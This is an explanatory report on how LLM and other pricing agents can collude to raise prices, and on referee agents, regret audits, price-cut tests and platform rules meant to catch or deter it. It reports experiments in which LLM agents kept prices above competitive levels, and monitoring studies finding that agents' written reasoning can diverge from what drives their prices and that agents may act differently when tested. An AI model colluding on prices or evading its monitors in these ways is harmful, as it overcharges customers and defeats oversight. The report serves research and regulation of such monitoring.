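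Consumer law also applies. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CMA's guidance makes firms accountable for what their AI agents do to customers, again including agents from outside suppliers. This covers some of the exploitation in the bargaining experiments. A seller whose agent invents reviews is responsible for them, even if the seller hasn't colluded with anyone.

The European Commission has confirmed that it is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing and coordination through shared data. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that none had yet led to an infringement decision, and that regulators hold the firm using the software responsible rather than its supplier. In the United States, Abigail Slater, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said when the RealPage settlement was announced that competing companies "must make independent pricing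 decisions".

None of these authorities requires a firm to install a referee agent. But a firm that has to monitor a pricing agent and intervene quickly will probably need some automatic check if the agent changes prices every hour. Under Slater's statement, such a check may block a price that the firm's own rules forbid, but it shouldn't use a competitor's confidential prices to decide what to allow.

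### How much this tells us about LLM agents

None of the cases above involves independent LLM agents that learned to keep prices high. The German software arrived in 2017, years before firms could use LLMs to set prices. In the travel agency, landlord and hotel cases, the competitors shared a supplier. In its March 2026 review, the CMA cites market simulations as evidence on LLM agents. The real-world studies it cites, by Assad and colleagues and by Musolff, concern other kinds of software.

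The German study is still the best evidence that automated pricing can weaken competition outside the laboratory. It matters for LLMs because the most plausible explanations for its findings, fast responses to price cuts and similar advice from a shared program, don't depend on how the software works. However, petrol stations sell nearly identical products at prices that everyone can see, unlike a headphone shop that grants discounts in private chats.

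Court cases could provide better evidence than outside economists can gather, because a court can order a firm to hand over its prompts, logs and messages. So far they have produced little such evidence. The judges in *Gibson* dismissed the complaint before anyone had to show how the software affected room prices, and RealPage settled before trial. Tacit collusion between independent LLM agents is even less likely to reach trial in the United States, because the plaintiffs would have no agreement to point to. California's easier rule for complaints may let some cases go further. A UK market investigation looks more promising, because the CMA could examine the agents and their effect on prices without first finding an agreement.

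## What a referee agent checks and how reliable each check is

The owner of the headphone shop wants a referee agent to refuse discounts that eliminate the profit margin, while a competition authority wants one that keeps competing shops from colluding.

### Whom the referee serves

An owner's referee can raise prices even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a pair of headphones costs the shops $60 and competition would bring the price down to $70. A referee that requires a margin of 20% of the price blocks any price below $75. If only one shop uses this rule, it loses customers to the others, and its owner will probably relax it. If all the shops use it, none of them loses customers to a cheaper rival, and every buyer pays $5 more.

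Competing shops might share a referee if one supplier sells it to all of them. Each owner then knows that the others can't charge less than $75 either, much as the travel agencies in Eturas knew about the 3% cap. A shared referee also receives every shop's costs and private discounts. If it uses one shop's figures to judge another shop's prices, it coordinates their prices even if the owners have never spoken.

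Platforms are likely suppliers of referee agents. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that they increasingly distribute their own pricing algorithms to sellers. Adding a referee would be a small step. But a platform that takes a percentage of sales isn't neutral. In the standard two-firm market, 100 potential customers spend about 139 in total at the competitive price of 1.473 and 148 at a price of 1.70, so the platform would earn 6% more at the higher price.

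Platforms do face some legal pressure in the other direction. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) read current US law as forbidding a third party to coordinate sellers on an algorithm it knows will produce prices above the competitive level. They expect platforms such as Airbnb and eBay to want a test to keep such algorithms off their recommended lists. Still, it seems safest for each owner to set its own discount rules, and for someone who doesn't profit from high prices to look for collusion between shops.

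### What a referee can do

A referee agent can review a discount decision before it takes effect, because a customer will wait a few seconds for an answer. Collusion between shops only becomes visible over many rounds of prices, so a referee has to look for it in records and intervene later.

Idowu and colleagues list the powers a referee can have. It can reject an agent's output and make it try again under stricter rules, subtract a penalty from its score, or lower a trust rating that determines how much business it gets. It can take away tools, shared memory or a communication channel. It can also confine the agent to a few customers, suspend it or ban it permanently, with harsher measures for repeated offences. In Garra's simulated market, the penalty is largest while prices stay above the competitive level and shrinks as they come down.

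Idowu and colleagues point out that an owner can change a banned agent slightly and release it as a new one at almost no cost. Penalties on the firm avoid this problem but don't solve the harder one of attribution. When two shops' prices gradually rise together, the records may not show which agent caused it.

### A discount request

Suppose the headphones have a list price of $100 and cost the shop $60, and the owner requires a margin of at least 20% of the price. A customer complains about a late parcel, and the discount agent asks the referee to approve 25% off. The shop would keep $15 of a $75 price, which is exactly 20%, so the request passes.

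Suppose the agent also promises $10 of store credit. The customer in effect pays $65, and the shop keeps $5, a margin of 7.7%. A referee that reads only the discount still calculates 20%. The credit may cost the shop less than $10. If the customer spends it on goods they would not otherwise have bought, and those goods also cost the shop 60% of their price, the credit costs $6. The margin is then $9 on $75, or 12%, and the request still fails.

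Free accessories, free shipping, partial refunds and longer warranties work the same way. The referee has to convert each into a dollar value and add them up, including anything the agent granted earlier. Two successive 15% discounts, each modest on its own, bring the price down to $72.25 and the margin to 17%.

The referee also has to check the reason for a discount. Anyone can claim that a parcel was late, so the referee should look up the delivery date instead of relying on the discount agent's summary.

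The referee also checks whether the discount agent has the authority to grant a discount. The agent might be allowed to grant up to 10% alone and up to 25% with the referee's approval, while anything more requires a person. If someone claims in the chat that a manager has already agreed to 40%, the referee should look for the approval in a record that neither the customer nor the discount agent can edit, rather than accept the claim.

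A discount can pass all these checks and still be unfair. If two customers' parcels arrive three days late and one customer gets 25% off because her shopping agent bargains harder, neither request looks wrong on its own, so the referee has to compare each concession with what other customers received for the same complaint. This protects weak bargainers and can also alert the owner to a discount agent that keeps favouring one customer.

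Most of these checks are arithmetic or lookups, so an ordinary program can do them almost perfectly if the records are right. Others require judgment, such as deciding whether a scratch justifies a $20 refund. An LLM can make that decision, but if it is the same model as the discount agent, it may make the same mistakes.

The owner's referee also knows that the headphones cost $60. A referee that looks for collusion usually doesn't know the cost, so its findings are much less certain.

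### Price patterns

The simplest check for collusion uses only prices. Economists call such checks screens, and typical ones flag prices that rarely change or that match competitors' prices. Idowu and colleagues describe how authorities already screen bids in electricity markets and public procurement, then refer suspicious cases for a deeper audit.

A price that hardly moves when costs change is at least a clue to collusion. If the unit cost in the standard two-firm market rises from 1.00 to 1.10, the competitive price rises by 9 cents, from 1.473 to 1.563. The monopoly price rises by only 3 cents, from 1.925 to 1.953, because firms that already charge so much would lose many customers by charging more. The exact figures depend on how demand works.

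However, when costs and demand don't change, two competing firms would also charge the same price round after round, so a screen for rigid or matching prices would flag them. It would also miss high prices that keep changing and don't match.

Prices that move together are also weak evidence of collusion. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, so they all charge more then. Hartline and colleagues use this example to argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices.

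Honest firms' bids can be highly correlated. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 77,684 bids from 24 days of real auctions and estimated that a screen would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81 to keep false alarms at 5%. Collecting more data doesn't lower that threshold, because honest bids do rise and fall together.

### The regret audit

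The audit that Hartline, Long and Zhang propose looks at one seller at a time. A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most, given what its rivals charge. A colluding seller keeps its price high and passes up the extra profit that a lower price would bring. The audit measures how much profit the seller has passed up:

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

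- $p_t$ is the seller's price in round $t$, and $T$ is the number of rounds.
- $c$ is the cost of a unit.
- $x_t(p)$ is what the seller would have sold at price $p$ in round $t$, with its rivals' prices unchanged.
- $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each price with another one, for example 60 wherever the seller charged 66.

Hartline and colleagues call $R$ calibrated regret, another name for swap regret. A seller passes if $R$ is close to zero. If both shops in the standard market charge 1.925, each could earn 7.4 more per round by undercutting the other, so $R$ is 7.4. If both charge 1.473, $R$ is zero.

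An example from the same paper (with its prices multiplied by 100) shows why the audit replaces each price separately. Two sellers have costs of $10 and $20, and customers value each product at $0 to $100. The first seller can recognise customers who value both products at $50 or less. It charges them $30 and everyone else $66, the same price its rival charges.

This earns the seller about $17.80 per potential customer. No single price would have earned more than $17.73, so the seller would pass a weaker audit that compares its profit only with that of the best fixed price. But if it had charged $60 whenever it charged $66, it would have earned $19.11. Its calibrated regret is therefore at least $1.31, and it fails the stronger audit.

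### What the audit needs and what it misses

An auditor can't observe what a seller would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues therefore want the pricing program to vary its price at random and, in each round, record the price, the sales, and the probability it gave each possible price. If it charged $60 with a probability of 10% and sold one pair, the auditor counts ten sales at $60 for that round and none at any other price. Each round's estimates are far off, but their average over many rounds is right.

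LLM agents don't produce such records by default. An agent writes down one price, and nobody knows how likely it was to choose another. A simple program around the LLM could occasionally replace its price with a random one and log the probabilities, at the cost of some profit.

The number of rounds is a bigger obstacle. The audit's guarantee requires

$$T \;\ge\; 2\,\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\,\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

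where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest of them, $r$ the regret that the regulator tolerates, $\underline{\pi}$ the smallest probability of any price, and $\alpha$ the error rate. With ten prices, a tolerance of 5% of the highest price, a smallest probability of 1% and an error rate of 5%, this comes to 6.8 billion rounds. A shop that reprices every hour has 8,760 rounds a year.

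This formula covers the worst case, and fewer rounds may be enough in practice. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) audited simulated sellers after a million rounds. The hourly shop would still need 114 years to collect that many. They consider the method better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

The 2025 paper also makes the audit less demanding. The original version required a seller to try every price now and then, but the refined one allows a shop never to charge, for example, $93. Because people don't buy more at a higher price, sales at $93 couldn't have exceeded sales at the next lower price the shop used, say $90. The auditor assumes they would have been equal, which gives the largest regret consistent with the data. The auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible cost, keeps the lowest result, adds a margin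 for error and compares the sum with the limit. A seller that supplies too little data fails the audit.

Keeping the lowest result is generous to sellers, because a supracompetitive price looks competitive if the auditor assumes a high enough cost.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that ordinary learning programs can pass the audit in this way. They let two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 compete, and the prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice the example limit of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was only 0.003, so the seller would pass if the auditor considered that cost possible. They recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, and suggest that pricing software could be required to log the costs sellers enter.

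The audit also fails sellers that are merely bad at pricing. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are readily available. This seems fair when an agent sticks to an absurdly high price, but an agent that sells below cost also has high regret, and penalising it would only hurt customers.

Despite these limits, the audit has the practical advantage of using only the seller's own records. A firm could therefore run it without seeing a competitor's confidential data, and a supplier that serves many firms could keep each firm's records separate.

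### Inserting a price cut

High prices count as collusion in the strict sense only if rivals punish a price cut. The most direct way to test this is to force a price cut. An auditor copies all the agents, with their full histories, into a test market, makes one copy cut its price for a single round, and lets the market continue.

In the standard market, an agent that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 gains 7.4 in that round. The cut loses money overall if the rival's response lowers the agent's profits in later rounds by more than that. A rival that is only competing would also cut its price, since its most profitable answer to 1.66 is about 1.55. A rival that is punishing the cut goes below 1.55, which hurts both firms, and afterwards both return to 1.925. A firm that maximised its profit each round would have no reason to return to that price.

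*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) turns this into a systematic check for programs that remember only the last round. The auditor freezes both programs, shows them every possible pair of last prices and records which pair they choose next. Drawing an arrow from each pair to the next gives a map of how prices move from any starting point.

They first studied a version of the standard market with just three prices: the competitive price, the monopoly price and the midpoint, which give nine possible pairs of prices. In a competitive example, every pair leads straight to the low price. In the collusive examples, any deviation leads first to the low price, as punishment, and only then back to the high one.

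They then tested whether such detours reveal collusion among Q-learning programs, using 1,800 pairs of programs with fifteen prices each. Three measures of the detours had correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the profit gain, ignoring the sign. This signal is useful, especially because the auditor doesn't need to know costs or demand. But even a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation, and an auditor would still have to choose a cut-off and find out how many non-colluding programs it flags.

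The measures also miss firms that punish forever. In the three-price market, 28 of the 101 equilibria look competitive on the map, but 27 of these include a high price that the threat of a permanent price war sustains. They look competitive because prices never recover after a cut, so most starting points lead to the low price. An auditor who introduced a price cut while the market was actually at the high price would see the price collapse.

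An auditor cannot test how an LLM agent responds to every situation it might face. The agents in Fish and colleagues' study saw their own notes and 100 periods of prices, which could combine in far more ways than an auditor could try. The auditor would have to pick a few situations and repeat each one many times, because an LLM's answers vary.

The copies must also include the real rivals. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs that had learned against other opponents, the collusion broke down. A shop that tests its own agent against a substitute rival could therefore see competitive prices and wrongly conclude that its agent doesn't collude. Only a platform or an authority is likely to have access to every agent in the market.

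Even then, an agent may behave differently in a test. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars passed emissions tests that didn't reflect how they ran on the road. Good behavior in a few test situations is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave in untested ones.

### Reading the instructions

A referee can read an agent's prompt in seconds, and it will catch an instruction such as "never undercut the shop next door". Prompts that look harmless are harder to judge. Fish and colleagues' two prompts led to very different prices, although neither mentioned coordination.

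Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran a similar comparison with nine models in the standard market. Both prompts asked for the highest long-run profit, and one added a reminder that a lower price may attract customers from the competitor. With two firms, the reminder reduced the average profit gain for all nine models, but by very different amounts. The gain fell from 0.72 to 0.02 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only from 1.04 to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

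With three firms, Haiku's profit gain was higher with the same reminder, 0.35 instead of 0.02. That may be chance, since each prompt had only three runs. Either way, a reviewer could guess that the reminder tends to lower prices, but not whether it would lower them enough to matter. To find out, the referee has to run the agent with several wordings and compare the prices.

A review should also cover the data the agent receives. Conjeaud and colleagues found that when pricing programs update at different times, as they usually do in practice, collusive outcomes depend strongly on the information the programs use to set prices. A list of inputs is easy to check and would show, for instance, whether an agent receives a competitor's private discounts.

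Reading source code is less promising. Hartline, Long and Zhang object that it requires expensive work by experts, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little about programs built on neural networks, which include all LLMs.

### Reading messages and reasoning

Messages between competitors, such as those agreeing on price floors in Anthropic's pricing game, are the easiest evidence to recognise. But Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that looking for explicit collusion isn't enough when learning algorithms set prices. Idowu and colleagues add that agents may coordinate in ways that someone reading their messages would miss.

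LLM agents can write out their reasoning before they set a price, which gives a referee another source of evidence. The referee could read this text for plans to keep prices high, but the text may not reflect what determines the price. Lee and Park cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models that used hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

Lee and Park tested how well pricing agents' reasoning matches their behaviour. Each market ran for 300 rounds and had two or three firms, all using the same model. The study covered nine models, one of them only in two-firm markets.

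In the two-firm markets, the researchers first compared what the agents said influenced their market with what statistical tests found. A separate LLM extracted claims of cause and effect from the agents' reasoning, such as "my competitor's price affects my sales". On a sample of 40 texts, its results agreed well with the researchers' own reading. The statistical tests showed which variables helped predict later changes in others. A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the two sets of links matched.

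They also compared stated intentions with actual ones. They used key words to classify each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. A price below the rival's previous one counted as competitive behaviour, and a price above it as cooperative. The gap between stated and actual intentions runs from 0, when both have the same shares of the three categories, to 1, when they have no category in common.

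The comparison for three firms was simpler. It compared the rivals each agent mentioned with the rivals whose prices helped predict that agent's own prices. The last two columns of the table show the two-firm scores.

| Model | Profit gain, two firms | Profit gain, three firms | Match of influences | Gap in intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
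| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Misleading reasoning does not appear to be a sign of collusion, since the models with the highest profits did not have the worst scores for it. GPT-5 described the influences on its market more accurately than any other model and still earned more than the competitive profit. The two Claude models had the smallest gaps between stated intentions and actions, because they said they would cooperate and then did. Lee and Park conclude that reading the reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own and that regulators should rely mainly on price audits.

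The conclusion is sensible, but the claim in the paper's title that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion goes further. Lee and Park themselves say that a regulator could identify the Claude models' coordination from the models' reasoning alone. Inconsistent reasoning failed as a warning sign, but they did not measure how often a reader who simply looked for cooperative plans would be right. The six open-source models never used cooperative language, and five of them earned less than the competitive profit, so such a reader might have done fairly well.

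Some of the measurements are also doubtful. Two agents that both hold the monopoly price for 200 rounds count as neutral, because neither charges more than the other did. The statistical tests can detect one firm's influence on another's prices only if prices move. In one three-firm run, the Sonnet agents discussed all their rivals, but the tests found only one link between the firms' prices. Agents that keep prices high because they fear retaliation would leave this kind of record.

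The profit gains for two firms are probably too high as well. Lee and Park's appendix puts the profit per potential customer at 0.183 under competition and 0.316 under monopoly, but their demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. Sonnet scored 1.04 with one prompt, which should be impossible because firms can't jointly earn more than a monopoly. If all the two-firm scores used the appendix figures, correcting them would lower GPT-5's profit gain from 0.56 to 0.30 and Haiku's from 0.37 to 0.08. The three-firm benchmarks are about right, so the finding that GPT-5 and both Claude models earn more than the competitive profit still holds.

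A referee can still use an agent's reasoning, which takes little effort to read. Plans to avoid a price war are a good reason to examine the agent's prices, though the referee shouldn't skip that examination just because it finds no such plans.

### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose a referee examines 10,000 decisions, of which 2% are collusive. If it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 180 collusive decisions and 490 innocent ones.

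| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the 670 alarms are correct. If 0.2% of the decisions were collusive instead of 2%, the referee would raise 18 correct alarms and 499 false ones.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the shop does with flagged requests. Suppose the shop earns $15 on each discounted sale, as in the example above, and loses the sale whenever the referee wrongly blocks a discount. The 490 false alarms then cost the shop $7,350. The referee saves the shop money only if the 180 bad discounts it stops would have cost more than about $41 each on average. If a person instead reviews all 670 flagged requests, at five minutes each, the work takes about 56 hours.

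A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second referee is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent, both referees flag 162 of the collusive decisions and only about 25 of the honest ones, so 87% of the decisions they both flag are collusive. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, they both flag 171 collusive decisions and 257 honest ones, so only 40% are collusive. A second copy of the same model may therefore add little, while checking the delivery records or inserting a price cut provides different evidence.

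Real referees are harder to assess than this one because the calculation needs three numbers that nobody has for LLM pricing agents in real markets: how common collusion is, how much of it a check catches, and how often the check flags honest firms. Experimenters can measure the last two in artificial markets, where they know the firms' costs and can compare prices with and without a referee.

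## Experiments that place a referee or regulator over pricing agents

The most direct way to test a referee is to run the same market with and without one. Garra did this with pairs of agents that used the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. Garra first repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment to check that this cheaper model also responds to their two prompts.

It does, although it charges less than GPT-4 did. With the profit prompt, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of 21 runs and above the monopoly level in about 5%. With the undercutting prompt, prices ended above the competitive level in 29% of 21 runs and never above the monopoly level.

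### A warning, damages and an extra seller

Garra then tried three interventions. One added a warning to the prompt that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and might penalise persistently high prices, though no penalty ever followed. Another deducted damages from the profits the agents saw, without telling them why. The last added a third seller, a simple program that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 every period. Each combination of prompt and intervention had seven runs of 300 periods, and the prices below are averages over the last 50 periods.

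| Intervention | Price, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price | Runs above it, profit prompt | Runs above it, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Extra seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.389 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

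The extra seller had the largest effect, but it is a competitor rather than a referee. It takes customers from the other two, which lowers the competitive price itself from 1.473 to 1.389. The agents priced below even that, so each could have earned more by raising its price. Garra acknowledges that this may be too much competitive pressure, and that a regulator would need a real firm to act as the extra seller.

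The warning lowered prices with the profit prompt and raised them with the undercutting prompt. Garra's statistical tests don't distinguish between these two effects, because they compare the two prompts under each intervention. The gap between the prompts is significant without a regulator (p = 0.01) and not significant with the warning (p = 0.25) or damages (p = 0.48). But a gap can close because the lower price rises, and with seven runs per prompt, even a large gap can fail to reach significance.

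Comparing each intervention with no intervention is more useful. With the profit prompt, seven runs were above the competitive price without intervention, and three were with damages. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The evidence for a difference between damages (three runs) and the warning (six) is weaker, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 27% of the time.

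Prices in the seven runs without a regulator may also have been unusually high. All seven ended above the competitive price, compared with 9 of the other 14 profit-prompt runs in the replication, which differed only in currency scale. Garra found no significant effect of that scale. If the difference is due to chance, the interventions look more effective than they were.

Only the extra seller appears to have clearly reduced how often agents wrote about price wars. Garra also reports a large drop under every intervention, from 1,610 sentences without a regulator to 503 with the warning, 670 with damages and 160 with the extra seller. But the first figure appears to come from all 42 replication runs and the others from 14 runs each, which would make the rates 38, 36, 48 and 11 sentences per run.

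The whole project cost about \$100 in computing, used one model and has one author, who calls the results exploratory.

### How the damages work

The idea comes from a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't change a cartel's long-run price, but damages that grow with the overcharge do. Garra's program first measures how far the average price $\bar p_t$ has moved from the competitive price towards the monopoly price:

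$$z_t = \frac{\bar p_t - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

From period 25 on, it turns this into a probability of detection. In the formula, $\bar z_t$ is the average of $z$ over the last 25 periods, and the probability can't exceed 1:

$$\phi_t = 0.02 + 0.8\,\max(0,\ \bar z_t - 0.2) + 0.5\,\max(0,\ z_t - z_{t-1})$$

The program also keeps a running total of the harm each firm has done. Every period, 90% of the old total remains and 15% of the new overcharge is added:

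$$X_{i,t} = 0.9\,X_{i,t-1} + 0.15\,\max(0,\ p_{i,t} - p^N)\,q_{i,t}$$

The firm's agent then receives a profit of $\pi_{i,t} - \phi_t X_{i,t}$. The program deducts the expected penalty every period instead of imposing a large fine at random.

If both firms charge 1.925 for a long time, the probability of detection is 0.66 and each firm's total harm is about 24.8, so the program deducts 16.3 from a profit of 33.7. That leaves 17.4, less than the 22.3 each would earn at the competitive price.

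At lower prices, however, collusion is still profitable. At 1.65 the deduction is only about 2, which leaves each firm with 26.9, or 20% more than it would earn under competition. With these settings, the damages lower the most profitable common price from 1.925 to about 1.65, which is still above the competitive price.

The agents nevertheless ended at 1.508 on average. Perhaps they tried high prices, saw their profits shrink as the damages built up, and then cut prices further than they needed to. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Some agents still wrote about stable coordination, but at around \$1.47.

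The program requires the competitive and monopoly prices, which real regulators can only estimate. If a unit costs 1.26 but the regulator believes it costs 1, two honestly competing firms will charge about 1.70, and the program would then take about a fifth of their profits.

### Fines for dividing a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller system of enforcement on a different kind of collusion. They used the market from Lin and colleagues' experiment, in which two firms choose how much to make of two goods. One firm can make the first good for \$40 a unit and the second for \$50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The price of each good is \$100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms make.

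In one version of the market, the agents had no rules. In another, their prompt banned collusion, market division and output restriction, and mentioned possible monitoring. The third version had published rules and a program that enforced them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call these rules a governance graph because they list the states a firm can be in (such as active, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them.

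Enforcement works as follows:

1. Before the first round, the system publishes the states, the permitted moves and the penalties in a file that stays the same for the whole run.
2. At the start of each round, each firm's agent receives a notice with both firms' status, any penalties and advice on how to recover.
3. The agents choose their quantities.
4. A detection program, which uses fixed thresholds and no LLM, checks the market's public history. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at once, output levels that stay close together, goods that one firm dominates and firms that specialise in one good. If a threshold is crossed, it opens a case.
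5. A second program checks that the rules permit the proposed sanction, applies it and records it in a log that nobody can edit.
6. The market sets prices, and the agents see the results and update their notes.

Firms receive a warning for a first offence, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit for repeated offences, with a minimum fine of \$200. Persistent offenders may also have to stop producing for several rounds. Firms that behave well for two rounds earn a credit that reduces later fines.

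The fines follow a simple condition. If $p$ is the probability of a sanction, $S$ its cost to the firm and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from collusion, collusion stops paying when

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

If each firm makes only its cheaper good and charges the monopoly price, it earns \$1,800 a round, which is \$356 more than the \$1,444 it earns under competition. The lowest fine, 35%, costs \$630, so it removes the gain if the firm expects to pay it in at least 57% of rounds.

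Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each version 90 times. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs, and scored the severity of collusion from 0 to 4.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |

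Enforcement lowered average severity for all six pairs of models, but the written ban had mixed effects. Under the ban, severity fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini agents.

The threat of fines alone was not enough. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times, because its rules blocked another 244 suspension requests.

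### What the severity score leaves out

A formula scored the runs, which avoids the bias a human or LLM judge might bring. But the formula uses the same two measures that help trigger the sanctions: how far one firm dominates a good, and how far a firm specialises in one good. The notices also told firms to diversify across goods, which directly lowers the score. The experiment therefore shows that agents will change a behaviour when they are fined for it and told how to avoid the fines, but not that they stopped colluding in ways the program didn't measure.

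The score also ignores prices, so it could rate an outcome badly even when prices are below the competitive level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that Lin's agents often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. With the costs and demand above, the price is then \$57.50, below the competitive price of \$63.33, and each firm earns about \$1,438, slightly less than under competition. The formula would still give this outcome a 4, the worst score, because the firms specialise so heavily.

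The reported profits don't show whether this happened. The paper's index of excess profit appears to divide the profit from a whole run by the competitive profit from a single round. Without rules, the two firms together earned \$79,829 per run on average, while two competing firms would earn about \$2,889 per round. If a run lasted 28 rounds or more, even the firms without rules earned less than they would have under competition. Profits were even lower under enforcement, but the fines account for part of that drop.

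It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines and how much from the notices. Each firm learned from the notices whether it was currently in trouble and what to do about it, while the written ban stayed the same every round. A version with the same notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the penalties in preliminary runs, partly by how well they reduced severe scores, then used new runs for the final comparison so that lucky preliminary results would not count in the final figures. They warn that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. They also suggest testing the system with more firms and letting the firms communicate directly.

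### Platforms that reward price cuts

A platform can discourage collusion without proving that sellers are colluding. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023), the platform shows a seller to more customers if that seller cuts its price. The simpler of two rules in Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), price-directed prominence, steers customers towards some sellers and away from the rest.

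Suppose a platform shows only the cheaper of the two products in the standard market and picks one at random if the prices are equal. The most profitable price for a single visible product is about 1.80. If two colluding sellers both charge this price, each is shown half the time and earns 27.6 on average. A seller that undercuts by a cent is shown to every buyer and earns about twice as much that round. Without the rule, undercutting the monopoly price raises a seller's profit by at most 22%.

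But the rule also makes a price war hurt sellers more, because competition for the only visible place pushes prices down to cost. A seller that fears losing all its future profit will resist undercutting if its discount factor is at least 0.5, which any shop that reprices daily easily exceeds. The sellers can also take turns being the cheaper one. Customers lose some choice. When one product is visible at a price of 1.80, 31% of them buy nothing, compared with 27% when both are visible at 1.925.

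This may be why simple rules weren't always enough in the simulations. Johnson and colleagues find in theory that steering customers can help a great deal, even against infinitely patient sellers who want to collude. But their simulations with Q-learning programs suggest that the gains may require rules that take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally, which stops the programs from taking turns and splitting the profits. For example, a platform could keep displaying a seller that cut its price prominently for several rounds, even if its rival matches the cut.

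Banerjee (2023), in *Combating Algorithmic Collusion*, objects that a rule of this kind can send most customers to a single seller, even in markets where nobody is colluding, and that this seller may be unable to supply them all. Banerjee instead proposes a rule that protects a seller from retaliation when it cuts its price.

The rule takes effect when one seller cuts its price and others then cut theirs. From then on, the platform tops up the first seller's income to its level just after that first cut. Suppose one firm in the standard market cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 and earns 41.2. Its rival then retaliates by charging 1.473, which lowers the first firm's profit to 19.6. The platform would pay the first firm the missing 21.6 each round. Retaliating would cost the rival money without hurting the first firm, so the rival has no reason to do it.

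Every seller then wants to cut its price first, because only the first gets protection. In theory, they all drop to the competitive price at once, nobody makes a second cut, and the platform never pays anything.

Banerjee tested a simplified version with pairs of Q-learning programs. They charged an average of 14.9% more than the competitive price without the rule and 7.9% more with it. The platform paid nothing in any of the simulations. The simplified rule needs an estimate of the sellers' costs, but it reduced the excess by at least a quarter even when the estimate was 10% too low or 25% too high. Even with the correct cost, about half of the excess remained, although the theory predicts none.

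The payments might not stay at zero in a real market. If the wholesale price of headphones falls, one shop will cut its price first and the others will follow without meaning to punish it. The rule doesn't distinguish these price cuts from retaliation, so the platform could owe the first shop money. The problem doesn't arise in Banerjee's model because costs and demand never change.

Sellers might also stage small price cuts to collect the payments. Banerjee argues that they couldn't share the money because no court would enforce the agreement, but tacit collusion doesn't depend on courts. Shops that compete in several products could take turns being the first to cut prices, as the firms in Lin's experiment each took one good.

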